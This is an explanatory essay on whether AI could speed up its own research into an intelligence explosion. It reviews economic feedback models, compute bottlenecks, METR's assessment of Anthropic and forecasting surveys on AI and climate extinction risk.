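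The model tracks the efficiency of AI algorithms, measured by how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700. Such improvements usually make the next one harder to find, because researchers find the easy ideas first. But they also produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research.

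Economists describe effects like these with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If a bakery raises its prices by 1% and sells 2% less bread, the elasticity of its sales to its prices is −2. In the simplest version of the model that includes AI, progress accelerates by itself if

*d* + (*c* × *r*) > 1.

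Here *d* is the direct effect, the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to the efficiency researchers have already reached. The effect through AI depends on *c*, the elasticity of AI capability with respect to efficiency, and *r*, the elasticity of the rate of discovery with respect to AI capability. The threshold is 1 because the rate of discovery is the amount by which efficiency rises each month. If the monthly gain doubles when efficiency doubles, efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each month. That percentage rises only if the monthly gain more than doubles.

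Suppose *d* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.5. If *r* is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and progress slows down. If *r* is 1.6, the total is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and progress speeds up. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | Total of 0.8 | Total of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
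| Fifth | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |

If the pattern in the right-hand column continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. But even if AI did all the research in the left-hand column, each doubling would still take longer than the last.

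The calculation leaves out the staff and chips that companies add every year. With those, progress could be very fast even if the total were 0.8. It could also speed up for a while, so an observed speed-up doesn't prove that the total is above 1. Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, creating another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop but leave it out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to be slower.

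### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the index's publisher, finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

On past trends, raising an AI's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments. This means 1% more research has produced about 1% more efficiency, so an extra point takes about 15% more research. If AI that scores one point higher raises research productivity by at least 15%, that gain is enough to reach the next point, and the acceleration sustains itself.

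Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Compounded over 16 points, a gain of 9% per point comes to about fourfold, while 15% per point would have come to more than ninefold.

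The 9% gain per point is an average, and the gain has probably been rising. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 11 points and doubled it again over the last five, the recent gain would have been about 15% per point, right at the threshold. Lifland and colleagues also infer that recent points added more than earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

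Naam's estimate is much less favourable to an intelligence explosion. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% takes less than a doubling. He cites the same model, so different inputs probably account for most of the gap.

Two adjustments are enough to produce a gap that large. The first is to lower the fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues call very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The second is to account for chips, which research also needs. A team that works four times as fast with the same chips doesn't do four times as much research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold speed-up in labour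 multiplies the total by only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4).

| Speed-up of staff over 16 points | Labour's share of research effort | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | All | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | All | 4.4% | 3.4 times |
| 4 times | One-third | 2.9% | 5 times |
| 2 times | One-third | 1.5% | 10 times |

The last two rows match Naam's range, though he may have reached it another way. They also suggest that 9% is a generous estimate of the average gain over this period. It could still be too low for the latest models, since the average could be low even if gains have risen sharply in recent models.

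In a note for METR, where both work, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration of their figures "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much faster discoveries come when AI gets better.

### Computing power for experiments

A company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, using figures on wages, chip prices, staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

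Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that one can readily replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that enough extra researchers could make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

But the best models also grew, so an experiment on a model of nearly that size now takes far more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu measured how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is effectively zero. If that estimate is right, extra researchers add little unless the company can also run more experiments, and even an AI that could do all the thinking would soon have to wait for experiments to finish.

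The data can't show which version is right, because they include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and the figures for research computing are guesses. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training models. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result if it stayed the same from year to year, but a changing ratio could make both estimates wrong.

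### Tasks that only people can do

AI might also become very cheap and plentiful but still fail at some essential part of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

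He therefore models two kinds of progress separately. "Capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on those tasks with a given number of chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must do slow overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion can happen only if both improve fast enough.

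The tasks left to humans may slow research less than Amdahl's law suggests. Under that law, AI that did 90% of the work could make research at most ten times faster. Tadepalli assumes that a company can partly make up for having less of one kind of work by doing more of another. With his figures, AI that did 90% of the work could make research up to about 370 times faster, although getting near that limit would take an enormous amount of AI labour.

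From data on recent progress, he calculates a "return" for each kind, which must be above 1 for an explosion. The return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain figures. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

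The high score for capability comes from METR's time horizons, so it relies on progress on METR's tasks carrying over to AI research. Tadepalli also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training new models. The 49% is therefore best read as the chance of an explosion if progress does carry over and a shortage of chips doesn't prevent it.

### Growth spurts and narrow progress

AI may also speed up some parts of its own development but not others. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls only by about half, and nearly all of what remains is used by the stage AI hasn't improved. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can be improved. If a program already uses a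 chip at 50% efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

AI could also keep accelerating its own development without becoming superintelligent. This requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms, and progress might stay slow in work that a computer can't score. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn new work from very few examples, and progress would then quickly broaden.

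### How long each cycle takes

These models treat progress as continuous, as though an improvement could speed up research the moment someone finds it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies how long it takes for a better AI to help build the next one. He shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if this time rapidly approaches zero.

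AI efficiency can grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. If each cycle of improvement takes six months, and successive cycles multiply efficiency by two, four, eight and sixteen, then efficiency rises 1,024-fold in two years, and the gains are still growing.

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) reports in *gw's Shortform* that outsiders estimate a very large training run takes three to four months. Unless AI finds a much faster method, any cycle that needs a new base model will take at least that long, though companies can also improve an existing model with shorter rounds of reinforcement learning. Ord's result is a good reason to doubt that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in a few days. It is a weaker reason to doubt that this could happen in a few years, because eight three-month cycles fit into two years.

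### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

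Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the evidence that METR could publish, which comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

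METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress needed for Cunningham's model. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI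 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The doubling has another possible explanation. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, only later.

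This explanation fits the public scores well without a feedback loop. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was the main cause. That counts against the explanation, but the redactions make METR's judgement hard to check. The cause may also be a mixture. The commenter dprkay (2026) finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

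Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. METR's figures support the starting point of that calculation, but one doubling can't show that more will follow.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

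In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has never seen, so lower is better. OpenAI tested all the models on the same text from its own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

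This is more direct evidence about basic progress than a benchmark, because companies can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. But it doesn't show what caused the change. gw suggests an explanation in which AI has no special role: OpenAI struggled to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. A model that appeared in about March 2026, close to the bend in the graph, fits this account. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up. If the fast decline continued for several more generations of models, a feedback loop would be a better explanation.

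Loss also doesn't measure anything that models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes that loss doesn't reflect this stage of training. He published Anthropic's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in reply to OpenAI's. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast.

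### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful experiment would measure how much a better model speeds up research. A company could randomly assign research teams its latest model or an older one, then compare their progress with the same staff and chips. On Cunningham's figures, a model that scores five points higher would need to roughly double research productivity for AI to keep accelerating its own development. Measuring lines of code wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but METR warns that this is hard to translate into research productivity.

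Cunningham and colleagues suggest studying the experiment bottleneck more cheaply by asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would add very little, adding many automated researchers probably wouldn't help much either.

Companies could also publish how much computing power they use to train each new model, which would show how quickly algorithms are improving. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to tenfold. Tadepalli calculates that, in his model, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined. Outsiders also have almost no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research.

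The companies have reason to keep these figures secret because publishing them could help competitors, but they sometimes publish them anyway, as OpenAI did with its loss record. To get around the secrecy, Mowshowitz supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report.

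## What surveys and past forecasts show

Until AI companies publish such measurements, most people have to rely on the judgement of AI experts or of people who have predicted other things well. Both groups have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their record is a much poorer guide to whether a superintelligence would kill everyone than to how fast AI will improve.

### The 2022 tournament

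In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on AI and other dangers, or superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting events up to about two years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, first alone and then in teams. They could earn money by persuading others and by predicting what the other participants would say.

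The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Few participants changed their minds after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they faced no risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern fits the explanation, but people who think AI will become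 dangerous only once it surpasses humans would also be expected to make such forecasts.

The experts were not a random sample. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, so the 3% comes from people with an unusual interest in the subject. The superforecasters had proven their skill only on questions that were resolved within a couple of years.

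### How the wording changes the answer

The 2047 date for human-level AI comes from a much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, offering $50 for a reply, and 15% answered. Together, the 2,778 respondents gave a 10% chance that by 2027 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that they would by 2047.

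But when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Even the 2047 figure combines two quite different answers. People who named the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

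The question on extinction had similar problems. One group gave the probability that future AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Another group gave the probability that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

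Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes January 2024 headlines that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered disempowerment, so the survey gives no estimate for extinction alone.

People often suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the figure, but it is also a reason not to rely on it, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

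Respondents may also write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". In a study linked to the 2022 tournament, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Those who first saw examples of rare events, expressed as odds, gave estimates nearly a million times lower, a drop that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably much smaller, but the tournament didn't measure it.

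Researchers at University College London (UCL) instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation, as Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. These results don't contradict the earlier survey, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Karanam nonetheless treats them as a correction to the talk of extinction. The UCL survey's response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which runs the competing survey.

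### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. In April and May 2026 it asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats a very good professional at nearly all the tasks in every desk job, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when that would happen, if it does, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

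Those years leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Including it moves the experts' 50% date to about 2057, about three decades after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. The milestones differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The median expert expected AI's longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had already put Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

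Panel forecasts can also be misread. In an earlier round, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress and later corrected it. The two are different, because an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario and still be sure that the majority would not.

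In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The table compares them with the older figures and with those from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question that Grace and colleagues used.

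| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow until 2030 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid until 2030 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
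| Audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment | About 50% |

The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, which probably explains much of the difference from the researchers' 5%. The panel's 10% includes disasters short of extinction, such as one that killed a billion of the world's eight billion people, so it doesn't necessarily show an increase on the experts' 3% from 2022.

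The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% if AI progress was rapid, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. AI's share was roughly 30% if progress was slow.

### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad surprised both the superforecasters, who had given it a 2.3% chance, and the experts, who had given it 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

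Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical forecaster did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

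Forecasts made since then have also been too slow. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts for the institute's panel, scored 18 months of predictions, including some he got wrong himself, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July.

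The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI did so in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18. He also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. They predicted the economy much better than they predicted what the models would be able to do, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow. But Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and 18 months of unusually fast progress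 will make anyone who expected fast progress look like a better forecaster than they may be.

Daniel Kokotajlo has a longer forecasting record. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams judges that it has "held up surprisingly well". Todd says events have since moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo also led. Scenarios are harder to score than lists of probabilities, and people remember the ones that came true. But two good forecasts are harder to explain by luck than one, and they are a good reason to take his dates seriously.

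### From benchmarks to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The tournament therefore doesn't support the conclusion that people who were right about AI's progress are also right about its danger. Those most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly often on 45 shorter-term indicators, so their outcomes will do little to show which side is right.

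A rough calculation shows why faster progress alone can't raise the superforecasters' estimate to the experts'. Their 0.38% could, for example, consist of an 80% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by 2100 and a 0.475% chance that it then kills everyone. If the olympiad result and everything since convinced them that such AI was certain to arrive, their estimate would rise only to 0.475%. To reach the experts' 3%, they would also have to think such AI about six times as likely to kill everyone, and a mathematics score is not direct evidence of that.

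Speed may matter indirectly, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A fivefold increase would raise an estimate of 0.38% to 1.9%. People who underestimated AI's progress therefore have some reason to raise their estimates of the danger. The size of the increase depends on what they think people would do with the extra time that slower progress allows.

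Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Someone predicting whether a government will fall this year can count how many fell in past years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of existential risk from AI have no such history to draw on and no standard method. Because no superintelligence has ever existed, the fact that none has caused human extinction isn't evidence of a low rate. Forecasters who estimate 0.38% and those who estimate 3% are both relying mainly on arguments like those of Yudkowsky, Carlsmith and their critics.

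Scoring the forecasts will hardly help show whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Even survival until 2100 would favour the superforecasters only slightly. They gave AI a 99.62% chance of not causing extinction by then and the experts gave it 97%, a ratio of about 1.03 to 1.

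### Why experts disagree

One explanation for experts' disagreement about existential risk from AI is that many of them don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Agreement that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly was 15% among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and 41% among the rest.

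Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. About 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. When Field gave participants a short text to read, in some cases a warning about advanced AI, their views changed little. A few pages can't teach much, but the tournament's participants argued for four months and their views changed little more.

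In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides seldom disagreed about present facts and differed mainly in their forecasts and their views about cause and effect. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that convinced them.

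Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects defences to keep up with each new threat, so that a personal AI assistant would block another AI's attempts at manipulation the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a mistake.

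They also disagree about how fast AI will improve, which the next few years should largely settle. It will be much harder to settle whether people could recover from a superintelligence's mistakes. LeCun can count every failure that engineers repair as evidence for his view, but Yampolskiy's argument allows for any number of repaired failures before one that nobody can repair.

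## Whether climate change or collapse could cause extinction

People's ability to recover also matters for climate change. Warming or a collapse could kill everyone directly, though warming would have to make almost the whole planet deadly to do so. Either could also leave survivors who later die out or never rebuild, even on a planet where people could still live.

### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

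| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everything, including dangers not listed here | 1 in 6 |

These figures are Ord's judgements, and he warned that the true risks could easily be three times higher or lower. Even if his estimate was three times too low for climate change and three times too high for AI, AI would still be 11 times as dangerous as climate change. The figures also include catastrophes that leave survivors, so his estimates for extinction alone would be lower.

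Ord looked for ways that warming could make the whole Earth uninhabitable and found none that seemed likely. Even with 20°C of warming, he wrote, some coasts and highlands would never become too hot and humid for people. He was still concerned, in large part because the climate might respond to carbon dioxide far more strongly than scientists expected.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord concludes that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, but he gives no new number. When he wrote the book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause between 1.5°C and 4.5°C of warming. It has since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Emissions are also well below the worst path that scientists had considered. Ord thinks the risk from nuclear war has risen because of Russia's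 invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race.

A reader who commented on *The Precipice Revisited* pointed out that the IPCC now expects serious harm at lower temperatures than it did in 2014, in some cases about a degree lower. This could cancel much of the good news from lower warming forecasts. It matters less for extinction, which depends on the most extreme warming.

### Heat, food and past warm periods

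John Halstead's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), written as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, gives a much lower estimate. Halstead built several models of the risk that warming would directly kill everyone, and struggled to get a risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. He expected about 2.7°C of warming under existing policies, the same as Climate Action Tracker's 2026 estimate. If people burned all recoverable fossil fuels, he would expect about 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C.

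Heat is the most direct danger. People cool themselves by sweating, which works poorly in humid air, so scientists measure heat stress by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. At wet-bulb temperatures above about 31°C, outdoor work is difficult or impossible. Researchers long treated 35°C as the limit of survival, but in experiments at Pennsylvania State University, healthy young adults began to overheat several degrees below that.

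With 11°C of global warming, the places where most people now live would pass lethal heat limits at some point in the year. Halstead expects humanity to be "much diminished" but to survive at higher latitudes and altitudes, and in air-conditioned buildings in the tropics. The RAND team ruled out extinction from ordinary warming for a similar reason. If humans can survive less heat than assumed, the deadly area would be larger, but places such as northern Siberia would still be survivable.

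Halstead argues that survivors could still grow food in a hotter world, because plants would have enough sunlight and carbon dioxide, the main crops are far from temperatures that would kill them, and average rainfall would increase. He can't find a realistic way for warming to cut food production by more than half. Losing half would cause a terrible famine, but the rest could keep billions of people alive, especially if they ate grain that now goes to animals.

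Halstead makes an exception for tipping points. In some models, clouds that cool the planet break up once carbon dioxide reaches about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times today's level. That could add 8°C to the 5°C of warming that would have happened by then. He thinks hundreds of millions of people might die, but he considers emissions on that scale very unlikely.

According to Halstead, about 56 million years ago the world became more than 17°C hotter than it was in pre-industrial times. Many mammals shrank by about a third, but the only known extinctions were among single-celled organisms on the sea floor. However, that warming was very slow, at 5°C over 10,000 years, or 0.05°C a century. A medium emissions path would bring about 2°C this century, 40 times as fast.

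Halstead therefore also looks at the end of the last ice age, when parts of Europe warmed by 2°C to 5°C in 200 years or less. There is little evidence that plants died out. Many large mammals did, but he is more than 90% confident that human hunters were the main cause.

Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, finds the geological record more alarming. He argues that global warming probably played a central part in all five great mass extinctions, and he cites an analysis that 5.2°C of warming would probably cause another. Halstead accepts that warming accompanied ecological disasters more than 145 million years ago, but he suspects this had to do with the supercontinent Pangaea, which has since broken up. If he is wrong, a great many species could be in danger, but humans would be unusually hard to eliminate. They already live everywhere from the Sahara to the Arctic,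 and can store food and move crops to cooler places.

### Kemp's compound catastrophe

Kemp objects that Ord answered the wrong question, because people could die out on a planet that was still habitable if war, hunger and disease struck together. He calls Ord's precise figure "largely baseless" and says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could lead to human extinction.

To show how climate change could lead to extinction, Kemp imagines a world that has warmed by 4°C by 2075. After a huge hurricane hits New York, NATO starts spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. Smoke from the burning cities blocks the sun, causing a nuclear winter, and nobody can keep the spraying going. When the smoke clears, the few billion survivors face 4.5°C of warming within decades instead of a gradual rise.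 Fish stocks have shrunk, and an altered smallpox virus has escaped from a laboratory. The survivors can't rebuild industry because earlier generations used up the fossil fuels that were easy to reach. The last human dies near Dunedin, in New Zealand.

No single disaster in this scenario kills everyone, and Kemp doubts that any single disaster would. He is right that the damage from a shock depends on the condition of the society it hits. The Maya city of Caracol survived one drought with few signs of trouble, but a similar drought coincided with a lasting crisis after war and inequality had weakened the city.

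The scenario is a good reason not to treat estimates of direct harm as estimates of the whole risk. But it has no probabilities attached, and the step that matters most for extinction, the fall from a few billion people to none, is the least explained.

### Climate change and war

One way to count climate change's indirect harm is to estimate how much it adds to other dangers, such as war. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. Countries at war might develop biological weapons or rush unsafe AI into use. Ord put the total risk at 1 in 6, and a tenth of that is about 1.7%, so climate change could matter a good deal even if it caused only a small part of the danger from war.

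| Share of the war risk due to climate change | Existential risk this adds |
|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 6% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 300 |

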